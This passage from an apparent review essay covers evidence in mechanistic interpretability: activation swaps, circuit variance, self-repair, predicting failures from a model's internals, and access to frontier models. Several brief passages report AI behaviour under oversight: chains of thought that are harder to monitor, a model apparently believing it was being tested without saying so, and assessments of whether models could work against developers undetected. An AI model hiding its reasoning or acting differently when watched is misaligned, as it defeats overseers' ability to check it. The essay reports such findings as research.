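The content-matched control gave a mixed result here. Activations from a different two-step question lowered the margin by 85 to 92 percent, so a large part of the effect is disruption that does not depend on content. Activations from the matching first step lowered it by 152 to 189 percent. They also raised the score of the intermediate answer, which suggests that some of the effect does depend on content.

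That content may be only the word "Simba". Yavuz copied the activations from a question whose answer is "Simba", at the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Neurons that only promote the word "Simba", as the Llama neuron promotes "John", could produce the same shift even if the model never uses Simba to reach "Scar".

A swap with *Hamlet*, in which Claudius killed the main character's father, would be more informative. If some group of neurons holds the main character and later layers look up the killer, copying in the group's activations from "Who is the main character of Hamlet?" should make the model answer "Claudius", which is not the answer to either of the two original questions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. For questions that lead from a city to its state and then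 to the state's capital, they found small sets of neurons that encode the intermediate steps, and they could change the answer by steering those neurons.

When Yavuz applied each group to other two-step questions, using activations from the matching first step, the margin fell by only 9 to 18 percent. These neurons are therefore not a general mechanism for combining facts, which a claim about a capacity for two-step reasoning would require. The capital-city neurons worked on every question but carried no information specific to any of them. Better evidence for the capacity would be a group that works across questions and holds the relevant intermediate answer in each. Yavuz examined only MLP neurons at the last position, so could have missed such a mechanism elsewhere.

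### Circuits that matter for every task

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested on a larger scale whether circuits recur across examples of a task and whether they are specific to that task. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, finding a color in the prompt, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. Each task had 1,000 examples. For each example, an automated method scored every part of the model, and the top 10 percent became that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of the example circuits.

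When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP layers, a median of 88.6 percent of an example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, but removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks. When the parts were single neurons, only 3.9 percent of an example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, but removing the task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's. Li and Subramani set the removed parts to zero in these experiments, and reached the same conclusions when they used average activations instead.

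A component that every task depends on cannot explain a capacity specific to one task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. Someone who removed a circuit containing these components and tested only addition could see accuracy collapse and conclude that the circuit adds numbers, even though removing it would also ruin the answers to science questions. Addition did have some components of its own. Removing those that belonged to its circuit but not to another task's eliminated 95 percent of the model's accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks.

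A neuron can contribute to a model's answers even if it rarely recurs. If a model adds with many small rules, a neuron for results between 150 and 180 should matter only for some sums. Sharing components between tasks may also be useful. Li and Subramani suggest that reusable operations could help a model generalize, and the Llama models that answered questions about Bob's beliefs seem to rely on general mechanisms for binding. But if tasks share components, researchers have to show what information those components carry during a particular task, as the swaps in the belief stories did.

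The choice of scoring method affected which components were in a circuit even more than the choice of task did. Circuits that two methods found for the same task had 23 percent of their combined components in common, while circuits that the main method found for two different tasks had 56 percent in common.

### New samples and new wordings

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked for the causes of such instability. They studied subject-verb agreement, indirect object identification and greater-than comparison in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. They first drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from the same collection and compared the circuits found with each.

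Some of the variation came from the scoring method. The standard method changes the input gradually, for example from "The books on the table" to "The book on the table", and multiplies an activation's total change by the answer's average sensitivity to it. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of this process and then stays at 1, and the answer's sensitivity to it is 4 in the first half and 0 in the second. The activation's contribution is 1 × 4 = 4, but the standard method scores it 1 × 2 = 2. Wu and colleagues multiply the change in each part of the process by the sensitivity in that part, which gives 4. Their circuits agreed across samples at least as well as the standard method's, and often better.

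Even with better scoring, circuits still differed between wordings. Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written in different templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because nobody can try every wording. They also argue that researchers cannot reliably predict how an intervention will affect the model on a new wording.

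Yavuz's results are more encouraging, because the subsets that had the largest effect on one wording of a two-step question usually had the largest effect on the others too. Wu and colleagues searched again for the most important connections in every prompt, while Yavuz repeated the intervention on the same 12 neurons, so the two studies measured different things. A group can keep its effect in a new wording even if other parts rank higher there. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that circuits can look different and still perform the same function. Repeating an intervention with new wordings is therefore a better test of a capacity claim than comparing lists of components.

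A fixed circuit's faithfulness can vary greatly between prompts. Wu and colleagues measure faithfulness by dividing the change in the circuit's output by the change in the full model's output. If the circuit's output changes by 0.08 and the model's by 0.02, faithfulness is 400 percent. If they change by 0.86 and 0.80, the gap is still 0.06, but faithfulness is 107.5 percent. Wu and colleagues conclude that extreme scores often come from this division and do not show that the circuit is wrong.

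### When other parts compensate for a removal

Removing a component can also have too little effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another sometimes compensated, which researchers now call self-repair. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it to cope with losses. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports self-repair for single attention heads in many later layers of several models, though the compensation was noisy and incomplete.

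Some apparent repairs may happen because a component stops opposing the one that was removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites earlier work on late MLP neurons that oppose an attention head and stop when the head is removed. Suppose a head adds 5 to the score of "Scar" and a later neuron responds by subtracting 3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 2, and the head seems less than half as important as it is. The paper treats zeroing, averaging and swapping as different doses of the same intervention. It also explains that a common measure of self-repair works less well far from the model's output, so researchers have found compensating components only in late layers.

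An ablation that changes little is weak evidence that a model does not use a component, because another component may compensate for the loss. In Chen and colleagues' three-connection chain in GPT-2 small, accuracy survived the loss of any one connection but not of any two. Testing every subset of a group can reveal such backups if the group contains them. Yavuz's selection method favored neurons with a strong effect of their own, so it could have missed a pair in which each neuron can compensate for the other.

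### Swaps that use an idle path

A swap can also have too much effect if it works through a path the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes this error. For the simplest case, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (u, v). The first, u, is 1 when the main character is Simba and −1 when it is Hamlet, but no later layer uses it. The second, v, affects the answer but is 0 for every ordinary input.

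A search for the direction that controls the answer might find the diagonal, which treats u + v as the variable. The Lion King question gives (1, 0) and the *Hamlet* question gives (−1, 0). Replacing the first point's component along the diagonal with the second's produces (0, −1). This changes v from 0 to −1, which can change the answer as predicted, even though the model never uses v to distinguish the two characters.

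Copying the whole activation exposes the error, because the result is (−1, 0) and the answer stays the same. So if swapping along learned directions has more effect than swapping the whole activation, that is a warning sign. Copying whole neurons is safer because each neuron receives a value it had on another input, but the model may still never produce that combination of copied and original values by itself.

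## Predicting a model's failures from its internals

If mechanistic evidence can replace a long list of behavioral controls, researchers who know the mechanism behind a model's answers should be able to predict the results of controls nobody has run. In a small test of this kind, Wen and colleagues' account of carries correctly implied which digits of a long sum the model would most often get wrong.

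*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a model's internals should have to predict its failures. Suppose one neuron makes a model choose the masculine "el doctor" when it translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. If all the doctors in the researchers' examples are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron could be detecting men or doctors. Only the second would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Switching the neuron off in those examples has the same effect in both cases, so distinguishing them requires new sentences, such as one about a female doctor.

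Lee and colleagues judged four families of methods by whether claims based on them are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and no family met all three standards. They rated attention patterns as not predictive at all, though researchers have used them in one of the most direct tests of prediction so far.

### Two rules that agree on the training data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of up to 40 parentheses as true or false. The true sequences in the training data were properly nested, and the false ones had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could fit this data by learning either to check the nesting or to compare the two numbers. These rules disagree only on sequences that have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not properly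 nested, which the researchers kept for the final test.

| Sequence | Where it occurs | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | training | true | true | true |
| `(()(` | training | false | false | true |
| `))((` | final test | true | false | false |
| `())(` | final test | true | false | true |

Every model correctly classified at least 99 percent of new sequences like those in training. On the 1,000 sequences of the final test, 66 models answered "true" every time, as the counting rule requires, and 28 answered "false" at least 90 percent of the time, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 answered "true" whenever the sequence began with an opening parenthesis. They cannot have relied on this rule for sequences like those in training, because it misclassifies about half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over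 from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on the kind of sequences they were trained on. If so, a researcher who found the mechanism behind these models' answers on such sequences would still have predicted the wrong behavior on the final test.

To predict which rule a model would follow, the researchers examined its attention heads on ordinary sequences only. They looked for heads whose attention distinguishes positions by whether the closing parentheses up to that point outnumber the opening ones. A sequence with even one position where they do breaks the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head answered "false" on more than half of the final test. But 32 percent of the models that answered "false" that often had no such head.

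They also tested predictions on models they had not used to fit the predictors. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen other model. Chance is 0.5. The training settings are the number of layers, the number of heads and the strength of weight decay.

| Predictor | New models with familiar settings | New models with an unfamiliar combination of settings |
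|---|---|---|
| training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| presence of the head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

A model's training settings predicted its rule better than its internals did, except when the combination of depth and weight decay was new. In those cases, the internals predicted it better.

Heads that predict a model will follow the nesting rule don't always help it do so. Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Models with one type of head then followed the rule less, as expected, but models with another type followed it more, so those heads had been reducing how much the models followed the rule. They compare their approach to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance. Such a link can support predictions even if hair color has no effect on pain.

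Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on ordinary sequences by only 0.6 percent on average, even when it had a large effect on the final test. An ablation on familiar items can therefore miss a component that matters on unfamiliar ones.

In a second experiment, 79 models learned to turn statements into questions. A model that moves the main verb's auxiliary turns "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while one that moves the first auxiliary starts the question with "Doesn't". The models differed almost only in their random starting points and the order of their training data, so the rule each had learned could not be predicted from their settings. A head that attends to the main verb's auxiliary predicted the rule with an AUROC of 0.76, although ablating it changed the models' behavior by less than one percentage point.

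This approach needs many similar models whose behavior on the new inputs is already known. No such collection exists for a single large language model.

### Checking whether the usual mechanism is at work

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether individual answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct are right. Its main method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a mechanism researchers have already found on ordinary inputs.

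One of their tasks was indirect object identification, as in the sentence about Juana, Kristi and the mango, where the right answer is "Juana". In the proposed algorithm, the model works out whether the answer is the first or second name and then retrieves that name. Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find the directions that encode this position. Suppose the model reads a reworded sentence and answers with the second name. The researchers copy the position from that run into the run on the mango sentence, which should change the answer to "Kristi". They repeat this with several ordinary sentences the model is known to solve. If 9 of 10 copies have the expected effect, the score is 0.9, and the answer to the reworded sentence is probably right.

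The researchers can derive the expected effect from the model's own answer, so they don't need to know the correct answer. This check can detect that the usual mechanism has broken down, but it may miss an error made within that mechanism. For example, a model that mistakenly computes "second" and then uses it in the normal way would pass the check with a wrong answer.

Huang and colleagues compared counterfactual simulation with two kinds of predictor that require no knowledge of the mechanism. One was the model's confidence, the probability it gave to its own answer, and the other was a probe trained to distinguish right from wrong answers. They tested every predictor on five tasks and altered each task in two ways that should not affect a model with a general solution. Half of the test items were ones the model had got wrong. Counterfactual simulation was the best predictor in 8 of the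 10 altered conditions. The table gives the AUROC for six of these conditions, using the best version of the confidence score and of counterfactual simulation.

| Task and alteration | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe at the last word of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| indirect object identification, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
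| whether a price lies in a given range, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| factual recall, different solved examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| factual recall, another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| multiple-choice exam questions, added distraction | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| following an instruction, reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

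The advantage was largest where researchers understood the mechanism best. For the exam questions, which cover 57 subjects, they knew only how the model handles the multiple-choice format, and confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation on the unaltered questions (0.810 against 0.785). The ordinary probe did best on the unaltered price and instruction tasks, but it was less reliable after alterations. On indirect object identification, rewording the sentences lowered its AUROC from 0.822 to 0.444, which is worse than chance.

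The results of counterfactual simulation also depended on the scoring method. With the new currency format, a simple version that compares the first few words of the answers reached 0.624, no better than confidence. The version that reached 0.856 requires a rule for recognizing which answer the model has given.

Huang and colleagues also found that activations with a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the score on the interchange test, were generally better at predicting whether the model would answer correctly. However, some activations in early layers had a high IIA but predicted poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. Prediction could therefore help researchers choose between two explanations that pass the same interchange tests.

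This is still a weaker test than predicting a control's result before running it, because Huang and colleagues ran the model on every altered input and used its internal state during that run. A researcher using their method would still have to think up the alterations, but could avoid marking the answers.

### Altered olympiad problems

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contest that sets the harder task. It concerns models that do well in the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a separate contest in which AI systems solve new mathematical problems. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solved it and a type of alteration, and must predict whether the model will still succeed or will fail on most of the altered versions. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) accepted the challenge as one of 16 competitions.

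Mathematicians generate altered problems by turning each original into a template with a short program that computes the answer. In one template, a triangle has sides BC, CA and AB, and the solver must find the length of a segment as a fraction m/n in lowest terms, then give m + n as the answer. The sides can vary as long as CA is longer than BC and BC is more than twice as long as AB. For BC = 8, CA = 10 and AB = 3, the program computes a length of 336/517, so the answer is 853.

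The organizers can also alter a problem without changing its answer by rewording it, renaming its variables, moving it to a different setting, or adding typos or irrelevant information. Experts can make changes that exploit mathematical conventions, or they can remove a premise so that the problem has no solution.

Štefánik and colleagues give examples of how much such changes can matter. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the triangle problem fell from 100 to 60 percent after rewording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's on another problem fell from 60 to 30 percent after typos. These are selected examples, and each percentage may come from only ten attempts, since all are multiples of ten. In that case, a fall from six successes to three could easily be chance. For the contest, the organizers plan to leave out cases where the original success or the later failure is inconsistent.

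The organizers planned to use 150 problems for training and 30 unpublished ones for the final test, with at least eight models, for about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. Before the contest, they tried two baselines on one of the smaller models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. A probe on the activations at the last word of the problem reached at most 58.37 percent (± 7.5), and a classifier that used signals of the model's confidence while it wrote out its reasoning reached at most 69.23 percent (± 10.13).

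The probe's result is therefore barely distinguishable from chance. The classifier did better, but the two ranges overlap, and each figure is the best from several types of classifier. The organizers planned to publish the final leaderboard on December 1, 2026, before a conference workshop, but the final results apparently were not public in the first days of December.

### What a good prediction would show

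The contest's answer key counts a model as robust if it keeps solving altered versions of the problems. This behavior is imperfect evidence of which AI "truly understands the problem", the goal stated on the contest's website, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*. The organizers can include only alterations that someone has thought of, and failures can have causes unrelated to mathematical reasoning. A model that fails after typos may have misread the problem, and one that answers an unsolvable problem may have assumed that every olympiad problem has a solution.

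A successful contest entry doesn't have to identify a mechanism. The rules allow entrants to use token probabilities and any other statistics about a model's outputs, so the winner might not use activations at all. Even a probe on the activations might only detect that a problem is long or difficult and therefore easy to disrupt. In that case, a classifier given only the text of the problem should do about as well.

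A predictor that uses a model's internals has to beat the best predictor that uses only behavior to show that the internals add information. If the model's confidence is calculated from the probabilities of the words it writes, it counts as behavioral evidence, and the 69 percent would be a score for internal methods to beat. Another contest could help establish how accurate predictions from behavior alone can be. AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open* (2026) announces a Stanford lab's contest to predict a model's responses to hidden test items from a small sample of its other responses.

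In the parenthesis models, training settings predicted the rule better than attention patterns did, except when the settings were unfamiliar. A similar comparison would help interpret scores in the olympiad contest, where every type of model in the final test also appears in the public validation data. An entry could therefore do well by learning that one model is generally fragile or that one kind of alteration is especially disruptive. Testing a predictor given only the model's name and the type of alteration would show how much of a score comes from such general tendencies.

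If an internal method beats all of these, the activations contain information about future failures that the behavioral predictors missed. If it doesn't, the activations may still contain such information in a form the method can't detect.

The evidence for a mechanism would be stronger if researchers used the proposed mechanism to predict a new failure. Li and colleagues cite a study of a counting task in which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) inspected a model's attention patterns, proposed a specific way it should fail, and constructed a "visual illusion" that confirmed their explanation. A probe trained on past failures can succeed by detecting almost anything that correlates with them. Correlation alone is a much weaker explanation when a model fails on an input designed from a hypothesis about its mechanism, especially if it still solves a closely matched input that it should solve under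 the same hypothesis.

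## From small open models to frontier models

Even when a mechanism correctly predicts a model's failures, it has been shown only in that model. Capacity claims usually concern newer and more capable models than the ones whose internals researchers have studied. Some findings have held in several models. The arithmetic rules appeared in all four models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, and the lookbacks appeared in models with 14 to 405 billion parameters. But researchers had to run new interventions on each model to show this. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what could justify extending a finding to a model that nobody has examined.

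### Five ways for mechanisms to correspond

Researchers often identify a component by its position, such as the first attention head in layer 3. This position doesn't identify a corresponding component in another model, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott therefore proposes five other ways mechanisms in two models can correspond.

Induction heads, which occur in many language models, illustrate most of them. Suppose a text contains "Bob fills" and later repeats "Bob". At the second "Bob", an induction head attends to "fills", the word that followed the first one, and makes it more likely as the next word. The induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends from each word to the one before it. This records at "fills" that the previous word was "Bob".

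| Correspondence | What the two models share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| function | components that do the same job, wherever they are | models of many sizes have heads that continue a repeated sequence |
| position | the same layer, or the same relative depth | induction heads tend to be at similar relative depths |
| development | emergence after a similar amount of training | induction heads form after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens |
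| relation | the same links to other components | an induction head works with a previous-token head |
| configuration | the same geometry in activations or parameters | numbers lie close to a helix in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama |

Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix, which fits Trott's definition of the fifth kind of match. Trott regards a match in function as the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same. The other four kinds can strengthen the case, or show how two models that do the same thing differ. Function also matters most for a claim about capacity, since a model that tracks beliefs in layer 20 has the same ability as one that does so in layer 40.

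Trott expects mechanisms to recur most reliably if they work directly on sequences of tokens and help to predict the next one. Induction heads fit this description well. Belief tracking is a less promising candidate because it is a concept from human psychology. The parts of a belief mechanism most likely to recur may be the general ones, such as those that bind a drink to a person.

### Previous-token heads in 36 models

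Trott tested the approach on previous-token heads in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. There are nine versions of each size, trained from different random seeds. For each head, Trott measured how much attention each token in a sentence pays to the one before it:

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

A(i, j) is the share of attention that goes from token i to token j, and n is the number of tokens. If the four values in a five-token sentence are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, then R is 0.8.

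Strong previous-token attention appeared around training step 1,000 in all four model sizes, after about 2 billion of the run's 300 billion tokens. One curve that depended only on the training step accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the strongest head's score, though larger models began slightly earlier and reached higher scores. The heads' location was much less consistent than their timing. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, and across sizes they tended only loosely toward the middle layers.

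This was a favorable case, because the models had the same design and training data and the operation is useful to almost any language model. Trott chose it for that reason, arguing that if researchers can establish correspondence anywhere, they should be able to establish it here. The study also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions, so it did not test whether the heads match in function, the one correspondence Trott considers essential. Two heads could start attending to the previous word at the same step and still pass on different information about it.

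Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 79 other nearly identical models to form questions, and the models split between two rules that both fitted the training data. Mechanisms may recur more reliably when the data strongly favor one solution, as they seem to with previous-token heads, than when several solutions are possible, as with a false-belief story.

### Circuits across sizes and model families

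There is earlier evidence that whole algorithms can also recur. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) extracted circuits for four simple tasks from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points in training. Each circuit was the smallest they could find that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

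They looked most closely at indirect object identification, the task with Juana, Kristi and the mango. Individual heads gained and lost their roles during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. The algorithm was also similar in small and large models, although larger models had larger circuits.

The circuit has the same general plan in Pythia as in GPT-2 small, where researchers first described it, but one type of component has opposite effects in the two models. Copy suppression heads lower the probability of words that have already appeared. In GPT-2 small, they lower the score of the right name and make the model worse at the task. In Pythia, they lower the score of the wrong name and make the model better at it.

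Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can learn, and all but the weakest model reached about the same final performance. The study therefore could not have found a mechanism that only large models have. The researchers also left the two largest Pythia models out of the circuit analysis because analyzing them would have taken too much compute.

Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, try to measure similarity between model families. They extracted circuits from GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters, matched the circuits' features by how similarly they activate, and calculated

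similarity = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one of them

The paper's text gives a similarity of 52 to 82 percent for addition modulo 113, but its table gives 68 to 82 percent for this task. The range in the table is 38 to 82 percent with factual questions and pronoun resolution included.

These figures deserve little weight. The 82 percent is the reported similarity between the circuits in Llama-7B and Llama-70B, which have 3,412 and 8,923 connections. Even if the larger circuit contained the entire smaller one, the similarity would be 3,412 / 8,923, or 38 percent. The formula can give 82 percent only if one connection can count as a match for several others. Uddin and colleagues also report that the circuits use frequencies corresponding to the divisors of 113, but 113 is prime, so its only divisors are 1 and itself. Their analysis also leaves out attention heads,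 although these bring the two numbers together in Llama3-8B.

### Abilities that small models lack

A mechanism cannot carry over from a model that lacks the ability it supports. Rivière and colleagues tracked performance on the stories about David and the wine through the training of OLMo 2 and Pythia models of similar sizes. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance, as did the smallest OLMo 2 model, which had seen far more text than any Pythia model. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, late in training. Evidently a model needs both enough parameters and enough text. Researchers usually choose Pythia to study how mechanisms develop because its checkpoints are published, but Pythia may have no mechanism for this ability.

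After the first stage of training, both successful OLMo 2 models handled David's false belief better than chance when the last sentence said what he "thinks", but worse than chance when it said only that he goes to get the wine. Post-training greatly improved the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the sentences about getting the wine but hardly changed its accuracy on the "thinks" sentences. The bias toward the original place after "thinks" persisted even when David had seen the move. So a researcher who studied only the base model might correctly explain the verb's effect in both versions but miss whatever produces the improvement after post-training.

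The same kind of training can also work differently in different models. In Laubrock's study, fine-tuning improved OLMo 2's judgments of negative statements largely by changing how the model represents those statements, but this was not the case for Apertus. Most frontier models go through much more post-training than these models did, and their developers rarely publish the intermediate versions needed for such a comparison.

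### When part of the computation is written down

A model produces each token in one forward pass, a single run through all its layers. The mechanisms that researchers have found for arithmetic and belief tracking mostly operate within the forward pass that produces the answer. Nikankin and colleagues ensured this by using only sums whose answers fit into one token. But frontier models often write out a chain of thought before they answer. Each token they write becomes input to the next forward pass, so they can use a result they wrote down earlier instead of having to hold it in their activations.

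Writing out intermediate steps before answering can change which algorithm a model uses. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by parallel paths and then described carrying the 1, which it had not done. If a model instead writes "6 + 9 is 15, so write 5 and carry 1. 3 + 5 + 1 is 9" before it answers, the description could be accurate. The model may do column addition across several forward passes, even if it finds each small sum by some other method.

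The model could also have computed 95 at the start and written steps that played no part in the answer. Intervening on the text can help distinguish these cases, just as intervening on an activation can. The researcher changes "carry 1" to "carry 0", deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. A model that relies on the written carry should answer 85, and one that ignores it should answer 95. But a model that normally uses the carry would also answer 95 if it noticed the mistake, so the researcher has to read the full continuation as well as the answer.

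When a model uses a tool, part of the mechanism that produces its answer lies outside the model. If it sends "226 - 68" to a calculator and reports the result, its neurons for results between 150 and 180 may contribute nothing to the answer. Its score on a set of such problems would be evidence that it can recognize a subtraction and use a calculator, not that it can subtract. Having the calculator return 157 instead of the correct 158 would show whether the model copies the result or checks it against its own estimate.

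Newer models depend less on written steps. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes internal computation more important again, but small-model findings do not become more applicable, because a problem that an older model could solve only in writing may require internal steps that no small model can carry out. Two generations of the same product may solve the same problem differently, so researchers reporting a mechanistic finding about a frontier model need to specify the version and whether the model could write out its reasoning or use tools.

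### Who can intervene on frontier models

Outsiders can already work with models close to the frontier. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which publishes its models' parameters, estimated that its new V4 was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Cammarata extends his claim about readable neurons to models with up to trillions of parameters, but he presents it as a working hypothesis. Understanding what a neuron does is also only a first step toward identifying a mechanism.

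The models in published studies lag behind the frontier partly because many researchers still choose much smaller models, which are cheaper to run and easier to compare with earlier work. For example, Shone and Dunlap did their study in a fellowship program at Anthropic and published it in November 2026, but their neuron for "John" comes from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Outside evaluators of closed models have mostly had access to text. When the nonprofit METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it API access to the model, including a version without the usual safeguards and one that showed the raw chain of thought. This access lets an evaluator study what a model writes in detail, but not patch its activations.

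OpenAI announced in November 2026 that four organizations would work inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Only some of the agreements cover the model's internals. The table takes Transluce's terms from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the other three organizations' terms from quotations in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026).

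| Assessor | Purpose | Announced access | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | monitoring and debugging training runs, alignment | its own platform for analyzing models, used by its researchers at OpenAI | yes |
| Transluce | reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations | a handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, transcripts | not listed |
| METR | finding misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | samples from training checkpoints, records of training and monitoring | not listed |
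| Apollo Research | testing whether models could work against their developers undetected | selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems | not listed |

Only Goodfire's terms explicitly include internals. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz says this looks much like contract work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes Goodfire as backed by Anthropic and reports that OpenAI considered buying it.

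Transluce has six weeks, beginning in early December, and is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI declines. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers that level of access, and safety researchers told NPR that the program falls far short of it (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

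All four assessments concern alignment and safeguards. An assessor studying deception could, for example, come across a mechanism for tracking beliefs, but none of the announced terms includes testing claims about cognitive capacities. For now, testing such claims on a closed frontier model depends on the model's developer.

### What developers have found in their own models

Developers can do everything with a closed model that outsiders can do with an open one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. They traced the drop to features for harm and refusal, which together reduced certain heads' attention to the right option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy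 to 93 percent.

The intervention shows that the model could still produce most of the answers and that a separate process was interfering, much as memorized sums can interfere with a general method for addition. Someone who saw only the 48.1 percent might have concluded that the model lacked the answers. The researchers ask readers to treat the result like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a closed model but not a frontier model. Anthropic released it as a lightweight product, and it was already a year old.

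Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, examined a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, before its release. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the more of the activation's content the description must have conveyed. With this method they found cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so.

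The training rewards descriptions that the second copy can decode, whether or not they are true, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods. A description alone is as strong as evidence from a successful probe, but it does not show the sequence of steps needed to support a claim about a capacity.

The most recent large study of Claude is apparently Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026. According to the summary in *Transformer Circuits Thread*, RSS Parrot's copy of Anthropic's research feed, Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, and much more automatic processing beneath them. If that is right, explaining those representations would leave most of the model's processing unexplained.

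*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's 2025 summary of its study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, states that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short, simple prompts, and that some of the mechanisms found may be artifacts of the tools. It also reports that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words, which is far shorter than a typical chain of thought.

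An account based on a model's parameters would also cover inputs that nobody has tested, because the parameters are the same for every input. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) attempted such an account for a one-layer transformer. They had to separate connections that help the model from irrelevant or harmful ones that exist only because many features share limited space. The same problem probably affects large models, since many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens.

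For years, Anthropic's team aimed for a complete account of models by breaking them down into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact, but it has moved away from that goal. Lindsey writes that the team now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behavior that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of particular incidents.

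## What kind of mechanism would count as having the capacity

Even a complete account of how a model adds would not settle whether it has the capacity to add, because that also depends on which mechanisms count as having the capacity. Philosophers have proposed several standards, and these differ on whether mechanisms that researchers have already found or ruled out in language models would count.

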